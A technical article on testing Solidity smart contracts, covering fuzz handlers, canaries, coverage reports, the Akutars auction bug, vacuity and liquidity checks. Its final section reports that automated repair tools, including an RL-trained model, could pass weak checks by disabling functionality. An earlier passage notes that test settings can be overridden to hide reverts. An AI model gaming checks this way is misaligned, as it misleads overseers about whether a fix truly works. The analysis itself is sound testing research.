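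The next failure comes from an amount of zero, which the engine also rejects. The handler now uses `bound` to keep amounts between 1 and the largest 96-bit number, which covers any realistic deposit without letting sums overflow. The deposit then fails because the user has not approved the engine. In the final version, the handler gives the user the tokens, approves the engine on the user's behalf and makes the deposit.

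This removed every revert, and the test passed. The total supply of DSC stayed at zero because the handler had no function for minting. The invariant now compared a growing amount of collateral with zero, so no deposit could break it.

The new test showed that deposits work, but it was a weaker test of the invariant than the first one. The original fuzzer attempted to mint coins without collateral, while the handler never attempted to mint. An engine without a health factor check would have failed the first test, which had 16,384 reverts, and passed the new one, which had none. The number of reverts therefore can't measure how much a test has checked.

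The course then adds minting. In Cyfrin Updraft's lesson *Debugging the Fuzz Tests Handler*, a test passes even though its logs look suspicious. The students add a ghost variable to check whether the handler works as intended, then change the handler to allow for the fuzzer's random choices.

A simplified mint function shows how those choices can prevent minting:

```solidity
uint public timesMinted;   // ghost variable

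function mintDsc(uint amount) public {
    uint limit = mintLimit(msg.sender);
    if (limit == 0) return;
    amount = bound(amount, 1, limit);
    vm.prank(msg.sender);
    dsce.mintDsc(amount);
    timesMinted++;
}
```

The helper `mintLimit` calculates how many more coins the user's collateral allows, and `vm.prank` makes the next call come from the given address. If the fuzzer makes a deposit from one address and calls `mintDsc` from another, the second address has no collateral, so the function returns early. With thousands of possible senders, this happens nearly every time. Forge reports many calls to `mintDsc` and no reverts, but `timesMinted` stays at zero.

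The handler can solve this by recording which addresses have deposited and choosing the minter from them. A small fixed group of users, like the ten in Foundry's sample handler, also works.

### Making the count part of the test

A ghost variable helps only if someone reads it, so it is safer to make the test fail when the count is too low. Foundry's `afterInvariant` function runs once at the end of each run, and a failed assertion there fails the test. For DSC it could contain `assertGt(handler.timesMinted(), 0)`, which requires at least one mint.

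Each new run also resets the handler's counters, so the assertion applies to every run separately. This is reasonable if runs are long enough. When a handler has three equally likely functions, the chance that 128 calls include no attempt to mint is about 3 in 10²³. In a run of five calls it is 13%, so the test would often fail just because the run included no attempt to mint.

If the assertion fails, the reported sequence will not help much, because Forge shrinks it and a sequence that does nothing also leaves the counter at zero. The tester has to look at the calls and reverts for each function to find the cause.

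The counter in the code above goes up after any mint that doesn't revert, even one that does nothing. If an engine replaced `require(allowed)` with `if (!allowed) return;`, every rejected mint would count as a success. To avoid this, the handler can read the user's DSC balance before and after the call, and count the mint only if the balance rose by the requested amount.

Even then, the count shows only that some mints succeed. A similar count would not have exposed the strict vault in the previous section.

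### When `fail_on_revert` exposes an over-restricted contract

When `fail_on_revert` is true, every call the handler makes must succeed, so each call is a claim that the contract will accept it. The quality of the test then depends on who wrote those claims and what they based them on.

Suppose someone writes a handler for the vaults in the previous section using only the specification. The handler keeps its own record of what the user has deposited and withdrawn. It deposits any amount up to what the user has left, withdraws any amount up to what the user is owed, and returns early only when its record shows that there is nothing to move. The paused vault fails on the first deposit, the gated vault on the first withdrawal, and the strict vault the first time the handler withdraws everything. The repaired vault passes.

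The record needs to be the handler's own. Foundry's sample handler asks the vault for the user's balance and returns early if the answer is zero, so the contract under test decides whether the handler tests withdrawals. This contract takes advantage of that:

```solidity
contract Box {
    function deposit() public payable {}
    function withdraw(uint) public { revert(); }
    function balanceOf(address) public pure returns (uint) {
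        return 0;
    }
    function totalDeposits() public pure returns (uint) {
        return 0;
    }
}
```

`Box` keeps all the ether it receives and never returns any. Deposits succeed, and withdrawals never reach the contract because `balanceOf` always returns zero. The ether in the box equals total deposits minus total withdrawals, since there are no withdrawals, and it is at least as large as `totalDeposits`. Both of the sample's invariants hold, with no reverts, so the test passes with `fail_on_revert = true`. (This assumes that the users have enough ether. The sample gives each of them 100, and in a long run they could spend it all, at which point a deposit would revert and the test would fail.)

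If the handler used its own record instead, it would try to withdraw the user's first deposit, and the revert would make the test fail. The sample also has a ghost variable for total withdrawals, and a tester who checked it would see zero.

An empty `catch` branch has a similar effect. If the handler wraps each call in `try`/`catch` and does nothing with the error, Forge records a successful handler call even when the inner call reverts. The `catch` branch needs an assertion that fails, as in the Trail of Bits withdrawal test described earlier. With `fail_on_revert` on, that assertion makes the handler call revert, so the test fails.

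A contract's author can also hide a fault by accident. Someone who believes that users must leave one token in the vault will write `require(amount < credit)` in the contract and limit withdrawals to `credit - 1` in the handler, so nothing reverts and the test passes. Adjusting the handler after each revert until the test passes can also hide a fault. Cyfrin's course uses this procedure, which was sound there because each revert had a legitimate cause, such as a missing approval. On the gated vault, it would lead the author to remove withdrawals from the handler.

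### What a strict handler leaves out

An independent handler is harder to write when the rules are complicated. To mint DSC, the handler must calculate how many coins a user's collateral allows, using the same prices and threshold as the engine. If the two round differently, the engine may correctly reject a mint at the edge of the limit, causing the test to fail. Keeping mints slightly below the calculated limit avoids this false alarm, but then the test can't detect an engine whose limit is too strict by less than that margin.

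A failed test with `fail_on_revert = true` doesn't necessarily mean that an invariant broke. In July 2023, a participant in an audit contest for the DSC project reported that two invariants failed. CodeHawks' *Invariant tests are failing for protocol core invariants* (2023) lists 41 runs, 5,212 calls and one revert for each. At 128 calls per run, both campaigns would have ended at the 92nd call of the 41st run. The setting would produce one revert and an early stop, but the counts alone can't show whether the collateral had fallen below the supply.

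The collateral's value can fall below the supply of DSC if prices change. Suppose a user deposits wETH worth $200 and mints 100 DSC. If the price of ether then drops by 60% before anyone reduces the debt, the collateral is worth only $80. The course covers this risk in a later lesson, where the handler also changes the prices that the engine reads. The original test passed after 128,000 calls, even though a price crash can break the invariant it checked.

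A handler that makes only valid calls also misses some bugs. If it never tries to mint more coins than the collateral allows, the test can't detect a missing health factor check. Foundry's mutation testing, which makes small changes to a contract to see whether the tests fail, could reveal this gap.

The tester therefore needs a second test that includes invalid calls, with `fail_on_revert = false`. The strict test checks that the engine accepts the mints it should, and the second checks that no call, accepted or rejected, breaks the invariant. According to the Cyfrin Updraft syllabus, the minting lesson covers both a loose and a strict way of narrowing inputs, depending on the setting.

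Whoever runs the tests also needs to control the test file, because if the contract's author supplies it, they can override the project's settings. In Foundry, a comment above an invariant can change the settings for that test. The line `/// forge-config: default.invariant.fail-on-revert = false` stops reverts from failing the test, even if the project's configuration file turns on `fail-on-revert`.

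## The Morpho lending contract: reading coverage and using canaries

The revert counts in the stablecoin test showed that every call had failed, but not where in the code. A coverage report can show where, because it prints the contract's source and marks the lines the campaign executed. Recon teaches testers to read these reports in an exercise on Morpho, a lending contract. The calls in that exercise reverted because the test was incomplete, though Morpho itself worked.

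On Morpho, some users supply tokens to earn interest and others borrow those tokens against collateral. A single contract holds all the lending markets. Five parameters define each market: the token users borrow, the token they post as collateral, an oracle (a contract that supplies the collateral's price), an interest-rate model (a contract that calculates what borrowers pay), and the maximum share of the collateral's value that a user may borrow.

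### Twenty-two passes and 28% coverage

Recon starts with the simplest set-up that compiles. Morpho's constructor takes only an owner's address, so the set-up only deploys the contract. A code generator then writes a handler for each function that changes state. Each handler passes the fuzzer's random arguments straight to Morpho.

Recon ran Medusa for 10 to 15 minutes, and all 22 listed tests passed. Seventeen of them were handlers for Morpho's functions, and the other five managed tokens and test users. Recon had not written any properties yet, so almost nothing could fail.

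The coverage report showed that Medusa had executed 100% of the handlers' lines but only 28% of Morpho's. Recon concluded that the calls passed through the handlers and then reverted inside Morpho. Without a market, nobody could supply, borrow or repay anything.

A few functions don't need a market. Recon put a canary after the call to `setOwner`, and the canary failed, which showed that the call had succeeded. Medusa reported the failure with a single call that transferred ownership of Morpho to a random address. Only the owner can approve an interest-rate model, so if such a call succeeds early in a sequence, it can block later steps towards creating a market.

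A campaign can also miss the contract entirely. In a smaller example from Recon, the test had no handler for the contract under test. Within three seconds, Medusa had made about 70,000 calls and saved 126 sequences in its corpus. All the calls went to the test's own helper functions, and Medusa covered no lines of the contract.

### What counts as a covered line

The handler for `supply` contains one statement, the call to Morpho. That call reverted and took the handler with it, yet the report counted the handler's line as covered. This five-line function shows how misleading such a count can be:

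```solidity
function withdraw(uint amount) public {
    credit -= amount;
    balance -= amount;
    require(unlocked);
}
```

Suppose `unlocked` is false, no function changes it, and a user with a credit of 3 calls `withdraw(3)`. The EVM performs both subtractions, evaluates the condition and reverts, which restores the credit to 3. All three statements have run, so a tool that counts executed lines reports full coverage of a function that can never succeed.

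If the programmer moves the `require` to the top, the contract still rejects every withdrawal, but only one of the three statements ever runs, so coverage falls from 100% to 33%. Coverage from successful calls is zero in both versions, and only this figure is relevant to function liveness.

**Echidna.** Echidna uses four markers beside a line to show how executions through it ended, according to a copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms. An asterisk means that an execution stopped normally, `r` that it reverted, `o` that it ran out of gas (the fee-limited budget for computation), and `e` that it ended with any other error, such as a failed assertion. The lines of `withdraw` should therefore have an `r` and no asterisk.

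Despite its definition, an asterisk beside a guard doesn't prove that a call got past it. The current edition of *Collecting, Visualizing, and Modifying an Echidna Corpus* shows `*r` beside all three equations in its example, although no call had yet satisfied the third. The assignment below them has no marker, so no execution had reached the end. In an older edition of the tutorial, the same lines have only an `r`.

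Looking at the first statement after the last guard is safer. In the tutorial, the assignment gets its asterisk once the tester supplies the right numbers, while the `return` below it stays unmarked even though the execution ended there. But `withdraw` has no statement after the guard, so the markers may look the same whether some withdrawals succeed or none do.

Echidna also uses coverage to decide which sequences to save. According to Trail of Bits, it records which instruction an execution reached, how the execution ended, and how deep it was in nested calls. A revert in a new place therefore counts as new coverage, so coverage can keep growing even when every call in a campaign reverts.

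The pkg.go.dev documentation for an early version of Medusa describes two counters for each line of code, one for successful executions and one for reverted ones. For `withdraw`, the first would stay at zero while the second rose, showing a tester that calls reached the function but always reverted. The documentation doesn't specify which counter is used for the overall coverage percentage. Reverted executions evidently count, since Recon's handlers reached 100% even though many of their calls always reverted. Successful calls may therefore have covered less than 28% of Morpho.

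Counting only successful transactions can also understate coverage if the test code reverts on purpose. Recon's smaller example has a handler that makes a deposit, checks for an arithmetic error and then reverts so that the deposit doesn't change the state. The deposit succeeds, but a tool that classifies lines by the outcome of the whole transaction would record the deposit's lines as reverted.

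Medusa can also produce a revert report, an experimental feature that testers have to turn on. Trail of Bits' *Medusa Reports* describes it as a list of the functions that revert most often, with the common reasons for each and a comparison with earlier campaigns. Foundry's table of calls and reverts, described in the previous section, doesn't include reasons. For Morpho, the revert report would probably have led the tester to the missing market.

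### Completing the test

The repository had no interest-rate model, so Recon wrote a mock, a simple stand-in contract that returns whatever rate the test sets. Recon also deployed a mock oracle and two tokens. The set-up could then approve the interest-rate model and a borrowing limit of 80%, and create a market.

Most of Morpho's functions take the five market parameters as arguments, and a call works only if all five match an existing market. Even if the fuzzer drew each parameter from 100 values that included the right one, all five would match only once in 10 billion calls. Recon stored the parameters in the test and removed them from the handlers' arguments, so that every call went to the market it had created.

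Next, the set-up gave each test user about 309 million of each token and approved Morpho to take them. Before running the fuzzer again, Recon wrote an ordinary Foundry test that made the calls a user would make. Supplying one token and posting one token as collateral both succeeded.

Borrowing failed with the message "insufficient collateral". Morpho multiplies the collateral by its price and by the 80% limit to find how much a user may borrow. The mock oracle's price was still zero, so the user could borrow nothing. Recon added a handler that lets the fuzzer set the price. With a price of 10³⁰ in Morpho's units, the user could borrow a million of the token's smallest units.

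Recon also added narrowed handlers for supplying tokens and collateral, which choose sensible values for every argument except the amount. Recon's *Part 2* reports that Medusa's coverage of Morpho rose from 28% to 77% after these changes, none of which altered Morpho's guards.

A tester could not have learned this from the original 28% coverage. If `supply` had started with `require(false)`, the first campaign would still have produced 22 passes, fully covered handlers and almost the same coverage of Morpho. The tester would have seen the difference only after the repairs, when a user with tokens, an approval and a market still could not supply anything.

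Error messages don't show whether a rejection is correct either, because a version of Morpho that always calculated a borrowing limit of zero would also reject the loan with "insufficient collateral". The tester has to know that one token of collateral at the new price should support the loan, then check that the contract accepts it.

### A canary that should fail

At 77% coverage, the report still showed two important gaps. In `repay`, every line after a certain point was red, meaning the fuzzer had not reached it. If a borrower's collateral loses too much value, anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying debt in return for some of the collateral. In `liquidate`, the lines after the check on the borrower's collateral were red.

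Recon wasn't sure it could trust the coverage report on `repay`, because the line that returns the result had no colour. Coverage reports do contain errors. Trail of Bits warns that the compiler option viaIR can make Echidna's coverage information unreliable and recommends turning it off. The release notes *github crytic/medusa v1.4.0* list a "critical bug fix for HTML coverage reports" in Medusa.

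Recon therefore used a canary, which doesn't depend on matching instructions to source lines. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```solidity
bool hasRepaid;

function repay(uint amount) public {
    morpho.repay(market, amount, 0, user, "");
    hasRepaid = true;
}

function canary_hasRepaid() public view {
    assert(!hasRepaid);
}
```

If Morpho rejects the repayment, the handler reverts and the flag stays false. If a repayment succeeds, the flag becomes true, and the assertion fails the next time the fuzzer calls the canary. This failure is the desired result because it shows that the fuzzer has made a successful repayment.

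Flags keep the canaries from interfering with one another, so they are better than putting `assert(false)` directly after the call, as Recon did with `setOwner`. A failed assertion reverts the whole transaction, including the call that just succeeded. If the only handler for `supply` ended this way, the test would undo every successful supply. No sequence could then leave tokens in the market to lend, and the canary on `repay` might never fail, even though Morpho works.

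Recon ran Medusa again, and all 26 tests passed, including the canary. This meant that Medusa had not made a successful repayment, but it did not prove that repayment was impossible. Recon extended its Foundry test to supply tokens, post collateral, set a price, borrow and repay, and the repayment succeeded. A similar test, which lowered the price to zero after the loan, showed that liquidation could succeed too.

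So by this stage neither Morpho nor the set-up was preventing repayment. The fuzzer hadn't yet found the right sequence of calls, with a borrower who had a debt and a repayment amount no larger than that debt. Recon estimated that Medusa might need 12 to 24 hours or more to cover both functions fully.

To speed this up, Recon added narrowed handlers for `repay` and `liquidate` and a canary for liquidation, then ran Echidna. Both canaries soon failed. A failed canary is much stronger evidence than a passed one, because it comes with a sequence of calls that anyone can replay. Echidna's first sequences were long and unreadable, but it shrank each to five calls and the canary.

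Echidna shrank the sequence for repayment to almost the smallest loan that Morpho allows. The sequence posts one unit of collateral, supplies one unit of the other token, sets a price just over 2 × 10³⁶, borrows one unit and repays it. Morpho divides prices by 10³⁶ and rounds down, so the collateral is worth two units. The 80% limit allows a loan of 1.6 units, which rounds down to one. At any price below 2 × 10³⁶, the collateral would be worth at most one unit and the limit would round down to zero.

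The sequence for liquidation is less convincing. It never supplies any tokens, so the market has nothing to lend. The user borrows one share of debt instead of one unit of the token. In Recon's test, a debt of 10⁶ units corresponds to 10¹² shares, so one share is worth a millionth of a unit, and the borrower receives nothing. The sequence then sets the price to zero and liquidates the loan, which lets the liquidator take the collateral without repaying anything. Recon's hand-written test also used a price of zero and logged a repayment of zero.

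The canary's failure showed that `liquidate` can finish without reverting. But the same sequence would have made the canary fail even if Morpho had rejected every liquidation in which the liquidator pays something. A stricter canary would set its flag only after checking that the borrower's debt fell and that the liquidator paid for the collateral.

### What narrowed inputs hide

Recon's rule is that a narrowed handler should call the general handler for the same function, and the fuzzer should have access to both. The narrowed handler then makes successful calls more frequent, while the general one still allows all other calls. Both update the same flags, so `hasRepaid` becomes true whichever handler the fuzzer used.

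A campaign may still depend almost entirely on the narrowed handlers, because the general ones seldom succeed. After both canaries had failed, one branch of `liquidate` was still uncovered. A liquidator specifies either the amount of collateral to take or the number of debt shares to repay, and sets the other argument to zero. Recon's narrowed handler always specified the collateral. Recon added a second handler that specified the debt shares, and Echidna covered the missing line within 5 to 10 minutes.

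The coverage report revealed that gap because the two options use different lines, but it could not reveal another gap in the same handler. The handler used the current test user as both borrower and caller, so borrowers could only liquidate themselves. The same lines run when somebody else liquidates the loan, so if a faulty Morpho had allowed only self-liquidation, this handler would have produced the same coverage and the same failed canary. That fault would matter because lenders need other people to be able to liquidate bad loans.

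Recon suggests using a random number to choose the borrower from the list of test users. The first part of the exercise puts only one user on that list, so the test would also need a second user with tokens and approvals.

Fixing the market parameters had a similar drawback. After Recon replaced the general handlers, the fuzzer could use only the market with the 80% limit and two 18-decimal tokens. Line coverage would not reveal this, because all markets share the same code. Recon later added a handler that creates markets with different tokens and limits. The fuzzer can also deploy new tokens with a random number of decimal places, which may expose rounding errors.

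Recon describes the final result as 100% "meaningful" coverage. The figure excludes functions such as `extSloads` because they only read storage and cannot change the state. This is reasonable for a tester who knows the contract, but it makes the percentage depend on the tester's judgement, which matters if coverage is part of a reward.

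## The Akutars auction: locked funds, and proofs that a function can succeed

The Akutars auction contract, which went live on Ethereum in April 2022, had a faulty guard, whereas Morpho's guards were sound. The contract took bids and paid refunds, but it never released the 11,539 ether left over for the seller, worth about $34 million at the time.

The auction sold Akutars, 3D avatars by the artist Micah Johnson, as NFTs (non-fungible tokens), each of which represents one particular item. According to calvwang9's *Akutar NFT Auction post mortem*, every buyer was to pay the auction's last and lowest price, so the contract owed a refund to anyone who had bid more.

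### One counter for bidders, another for avatars

The function `processRefunds` went through the list of bidders and paid each refund. The project could then collect the rest with `claimProjectFunds`. *SoK* (2023), a survey of NFT security, reproduces that function, which looks like this without its error messages:

```solidity
function claimProjectFunds() external onlyOwner {
    require(block.timestamp > expiresAt);
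    require(refundProgress >= totalBids);   // bug
    require(akuNFTs.airdropProgress() >= totalBids);
    (bool sent, ) = project.call{value: address(this).balance}("");
    require(sent);
}
```

The second `require` is meant to make the project wait until all bidders have their refunds. But `refundProgress` counts bidders, while `totalBids` counts avatars, and one bidder could buy up to three.

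The security company Beosin gives the final figures in *$34M Locked Due to Contract Vulnerabilities in Akutar*. `totalBids` was 5,495, and a third counter, `bidIndex`, which goes up by one with each new bidder, was 3,669. `processRefunds` stops when `refundProgress` reaches `bidIndex`, so `refundProgress` could never exceed 3,669, but the guard required it to be at least 5,495.

BlockSec's *How Akutar NFT Loses $34,000,000 USD* (2022) gave the same diagnosis on 23 April, the day after the launch, and put the locked amount at 11,539.5 ether. The correct guard compares `refundProgress` with `bidIndex`, so the fix is to change one variable name.

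The condition was impossible to satisfy in the auction as it ran, but not in every auction the contract allowed. As calvwang9 explains, the money locks if the auction ends with `bidIndex` below `totalBids`. If every bidder had bought a single avatar, the project could have collected its money. BlockSec and *SoK* both write, without this qualification, that the condition can never be satisfied.

### Which tests would have caught it

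A developer might have written these invariants for the auction:

- The contract holds at least as much ether as it still owes in refunds.
- Bidders buy no more than 5,495 avatars in total.
- `refundProgress` never exceeds `bidIndex`.
- The project receives nothing until every bidder has been through the refund process.

All four invariants held throughout the real auction. Once the refunds were complete, the contract was solvent, since it owed its bidders nothing and still had 11,539 ether. Counting the proceeds as a debt to the project would not have exposed the problem, because the contract held enough to pay that debt too. calvwang9 also found that the contract was vulnerable to reentrancy, so a fuzzer equipped with an attacking contract might have broken one of the invariants, but that failure would not have led anyone to the faulty guard.

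A canary on `claimProjectFunds` would have been misleading. If nobody bids, `totalBids` stays at zero, so after the auction expires the owner's call passes every guard, sends zero ether and returns normally. A fuzzer that moves the clock forward and calls from the owner's address could find this case. Even a stricter canary, which requires the project to receive some money, would fire after an auction with one bidder and one avatar.

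The test that would have failed runs every auction to its end. It lets the fuzzer make bids for one, two or three avatars, moves the clock past the deadline, processes all the refunds, completes the airdrop (the delivery of the avatars) and calls `claimProjectFunds` as the owner. It then asserts that the call succeeded and that the contract's balance is zero. If ten bidders each choose one, two or three avatars at random, the claim succeeds in fewer than one auction in 5,000.

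A test with one bidder who buys three avatars would have caught the bug without a fuzzer, because `refundProgress` ends at 2 or less and the guard requires 3. BlockSec commented that the project should at least have written enough test cases.

### Vacuity in model checking

Hardware engineers knew about empty passes long before smart contracts existed. They use model checkers, programs that determine whether a property holds in every possible execution of a design. Suppose the property is that a grant follows every request. If a design fault prevents any request from arriving, the property holds however badly the design handles grants.

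In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa research laboratory reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment.

Under their 2001 definition, a formula passes vacuously if some part of it could be replaced by any other formula without changing the result. In the example, one can replace "a grant follows" with "false". The property then requires something impossible to follow every request, and it still holds because there are no requests. A checker that detects this can warn the engineer. If the pass is not vacuous, the checker can produce an interesting witness, an execution in which a request arrives and a grant follows. The engineer can then judge whether this is the behavior they had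 in mind.

The same test can be applied to the property that whenever `claimProjectFunds` succeeds, every bidder has been through the refund process. If the bids are fixed to those of the real auction, the claim never succeeds, so the test warns that the property is vacuous. If the checker can choose the bids, the claim can succeed, so there is no warning. The witness might be an auction with no bids, and a developer who looked at it would have reason to ask for a more realistic one.

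Engineers don't always want these warnings. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which users did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. In a contract, for example, a rule about what happens after an emergency shutdown may be vacuous in a test that has no emergencies. The paper also notes that some definitions of vacuity need algorithms that take a lot of computation, so a user may wait a long time for a result of no interest.

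*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper about the software that runs AI agents, reports that vacuity checks have become standard in commercial model checkers. It finds no equivalent for the hand-written tests that decide whether an agent's work is acceptable. A fuzzing campaign with a list of invariants is this kind of test, and it can't detect a vacuous pass unless the tester adds canaries or counters.

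### The Certora Prover and its arbitrary states

Certora's Prover is a commercial verification tool for smart contracts. Users write rules in a separate language, and the tool translates them and the contract into logical formulas for a solver. A rule states assumptions, makes one or more calls and ends with assertions.

By default, the Prover ignores executions in which a call in the rule reverts. A rule requiring the user's wallet to grow by `amount` after `withdraw(amount)` passes even if `withdraw` always reverts, because there is no successful execution to check.

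The Prover's vacuity check detects such a rule by adding an assertion of `false` at the end. If that assertion passes, no execution reaches the end of the rule, so the original pass was meaningless. The cause may be a function that always reverts or a set of contradictory assumptions.

A built-in rule called `sanity` applies the same idea to each function of a contract. The solver searches for one path through the function that doesn't revert, given any caller, arguments and starting state. The rule would catch a function that begins with `require(false)`, or one with two guards that no state can satisfy together.

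The choice of starting state limits what a successful result means. *Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) explains that the Prover doesn't ensure that the states in its counterexamples are reachable. Whoever writes the rule has to exclude unreachable states by assuming suitable invariants.

In the paused vault, `paused` is true from deployment and no function changes it, but the solver can start from a state in which `paused` is false, make a deposit and report a successful path. In the gated vault, it can start from a state in which `owner` is an ordinary address. In the Akutars contract, it can set `refundProgress` to 10 and `totalBids` to 5. All three contracts therefore pass the sanity rule.

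To expose the paused vault, the tester can first prove that `paused` is always true by showing that the constructor sets it to true and no function sets it to false. When the tester then runs the sanity rule with this invariant as an assumption, it finds no successful path through either function. However, a tester would think to prove this invariant only if they already suspected the pause.

A failed sanity check is more informative than a passed one because it shows that the function has no successful path from any state, reachable or not.

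Even this conclusion depends on how accurately the tool models the contract. In an example from Bartoletti and Lipparini, the Certora Prover reported that a withdrawal from a simple bank contract never changes another user's balance. This is false, because the bank sends ether to the withdrawing contract, which can respond by getting a second contract to make a deposit.

SolCMC, a verifier built into the Solidity compiler, treats assertions as invariants over reachable states. A tester could use it to check that a function can succeed by placing `assert(false)` at the end of the function and looking for a violation. SolCMC should then report the violation with a sequence of transactions that reaches the assertion. But Bartoletti and Lipparini found that it produced such sequences for only a small fraction of the violations it reported, and often without enough detail to replay them.

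### Can the money always leave?

The property that the Akutars contract lacked is known as liquidity. In every reachable state, whoever is entitled to some of the contract's money can get it out by some sequence of calls. Its logical form differs from that of a canary:

- A canary fires if **some** reachable state allows a successful call.
- A contract is liquid if **every** reachable state allows a sequence of calls that pays out what the contract owes.

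Liquidity is harder to verify than an ordinary invariant because it requires searching for a way to get the funds out from every reachable state. Solvent, a research tool from 2024, checks liquidity for contracts written in a subset of Solidity. It takes a property, such as that a user with a positive credit can always withdraw it, and translates it into constraints for a solver.

Random testing can check liquidity too. *Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework* (2022) applies it to the contract that sold the Basic Attention Token. Buyers sent ether to the company Brave for tokens, and could reclaim it if the sale missed its target. One property, "No frozen funds", requires that it always be possible to drain the contract's balance completely. Another, "Funding possible", requires that the sale can succeed if enough ether exists. The tests found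 bugs that several audits had missed.

A random search can fail to find a way out of a state even when one exists. The tester can avoid the search by specifying the intended way out in advance. For the Akutars auction, that meant processing the refunds, completing the airdrop and claiming the money, as in the test above. If the intended way out fails, users have a problem even if some obscure alternative exists.

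The Akutars contract did have another, obscure way to release the money. calvwang9 noticed a second bug that let people bid for zero avatars. Such a bid from a new address costs only the transaction fee, and it raises `bidIndex` without raising `totalBids`. With the auction's final figures, 1,826 of these bids would have raised `bidIndex` from 3,669 to 5,495, matching `totalBids`. A solver searching for any way to release the money could therefore have found one while bidding was open. After the deadline nobody could bid, and there was no other way to release it.

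Liquidity can also hold vacuously. Nobody can deposit into the paused vault, so it owes nothing and always pays out everything it owes. The table compares three checks on the faulty guards described so far. The canaries fire on any successful call from an address that someone can actually use, and the sanity rule has no extra assumptions.

| Contract | Sanity rule, from any state | Canaries, from deployment | Liquidity, from every reachable state |
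|---|---|---|---|
| Paused vault | Misses the fault | Expose it | Misses it |
| Gated vault | Misses it | Expose it | Exposes it |
| Strict vault | Misses it | Miss it | Exposes it |
| Akutars auction | Misses it | Miss it | Exposes it |

A canary on deposits and a liquidity check on withdrawals would together cover all four. "Funding possible" and "No frozen funds" complement each other similarly, since the first requires that money can enter the contract and the second that it can leave.

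### Bounded symbolic tests

A symbolic test starts from the deployed contract, so it avoids unreachable states. The tester writes a short sequence of calls and leaves some arguments unknown. A symbolic executor then looks for values of those arguments that lead to a chosen outcome.

A test of the Akutars auction could have one bidder buy an unknown number of avatars between one and three, then process the refunds, complete the airdrop and make the claim. The solver can return one avatar if the tester looks for a success, or three if the tester looks for a failure. Anyone can replay the calls from either result on a simulated chain, but only the failure exposes the fault, because the success just proves that the function can work.

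The sequence has a limited number of calls, and the executor follows each loop only a limited number of times. If the solver finishes without finding a failure, then none of the possible unknown values causes one within those limits. A test with ten bidders can't rule out a fault that appears only with a thousand. The limits don't matter in this case because the fault needs just one bidder, but the tester still has to choose the right sequence. The executor also needs a stand-in for the separate avatar contract, because the claim calls that contract's `airdropProgress` function.

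Bartoletti and Lipparini's tool, Neuroforger, uses a language model for the search. The user writes a Solidity test with blanks for contracts, transactions or numbers. GPT-5 proposes how to fill them, and Foundry's Forge runs the completed test. If the test fails, the model gets an explanation of what went wrong and tries again. The tool was built to find violations, but a user could also leave the transactions blank and assert at the end that the project received its money. A completed test that passes is conclusive evidence that this can happen, even if the model is unreliable. If the model finds no solution, the tool returns "true?", with a question mark because the search may have missed one.

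### Is rejecting too much a safe failure?

A developer might still prefer a contract that rejects too much to one that rejects too little. A reverted call changes nothing and costs the caller only a fee. If a contract freezes by mistake, at least no thief has the money, and the owner may be able to fix it later.

This is a good argument for guards on money coming in. A vault that rejects every deposit is useless, but its users keep their tokens. Once a contract has accepted deposits, though, a faulty guard on money going out can lock them in. The Akutars project lost as much to its faulty guard as it would have to a theft of the whole balance, and there was no thief who might agree to return the money. Three years later, Digital Watch's *Over $3 billion of Ethereum lost forever* still listed about 11,500 ether from Akutars among permanent losses.

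That list comes from Conor Grogan, a director at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *$3,430,000,000 in Ethereum (ETH) ‘Lost Forever’ Due to This Reason* (Richardson, 2025) reports that Grogan counted at least 913,111 lost ether, or about 0.76% of the supply. The count includes users' own mistakes, so it doesn't measure over-restriction. The largest loss listed is 306,276 ether, which a bug in the Parity wallet software made inaccessible without anyone stealing it.

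Attackers can also cause rejections on purpose. In the Akutars contract, `processRefunds` reverted if any transfer failed, so a bidder could block refunds to everyone further down the list by bidding from a contract that refuses incoming ether. BlockSec wrote that nobody had exploited this flaw, but according to calvwang9, a member of the project's community used it to block refunds during the sale. That person wanted to draw attention to the flaw and lifted the block after the team acknowledged it. Beosin writes that the episode proved the flaw was real, but does not count it as an exploit.

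*SmartState* (Liao, Nan and colleagues, 2023) treats attacks that use reverts as a class of vulnerability, including those that block other users and those that undo a losing gamble. Its analysis tool found 406 new cases in 47,351 real contracts. On a set of known cases, about 87% of the tool's reports were correct. A rule that treats every revert as safe would miss the attacks that block other users.

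Temporary blocks are easier to defend, and a longer one might have protected bidders in the Akutars auction. In *How an NFT creator lost $34 million*, Taylor (2022) interviewed Hasan Gondal, a software engineer who had warned the team minutes after the launch and been told he was wrong. Gondal said that all the bidders would have got their money back if the person blocking the refunds had kept the block in place for three days, although the project would have lost its sale. Instead, the block ended within hours, the refunds went through, and the project's share was permanently locked.

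A switch in the bidder's contract could end the first block on payments, and Gondal's three-day limit would have given bidders another way out. The second block, the faulty guard, had no switch, and after the deadline no call could change the two numbers it compared so that the check would pass. An emergency pause needs either someone who can lift it or a fixed time after which users can withdraw without anyone's permission. A tester can check this by making a deposit, pausing the contract, lifting the pause or waiting out the time limit, and then withdrawing the full amount.

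## Guards and patches written by language models: FLAMES and EVMbench

Developers usually fix a vulnerability in a smart contract by adding a guard. As the first section proved, an added guard can't break an invariant that the contract already satisfies, so checking invariants can't show that the guard is too strict. Anyone who tests automatic repairs therefore needs separate evidence that people can still use the contract as before. Two recent evaluations of language models require a repair to block the attack and keep the contract's functions working. One evaluates FLAMES, a model trained to write guards. The other is EVMbench, a benchmark in which AI agents repair contracts that auditors found to be faulty.

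### Repairs that delete functionality

Automatic program repair had this problem before smart contracts existed. Early repair tools changed a faulty program until it passed its tests, then reported the result as a patch. In 2015, Zichao Qi and colleagues examined patches from three such tools and found that most were wrong. Many had passed weak test suites by deleting functionality. They also built Kali, a tool that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the other three.

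A Solidity repair tool can disable a function without deleting anything, by adding one `require` whose condition is never true. Many of the methods for checking repairs could miss this. *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (Bobadilla, Jin and Monperrus, 2025) surveyed 20 repair tools for smart contracts. Most of the tools' patches had been validated by hand or with a static analyser, which reads code without running it. One tool, RLRep, was trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward depended on whether the patch compiled, whether detectors still found the vulnerability, and the code's entropy and similarity, none of which requires a function to work.

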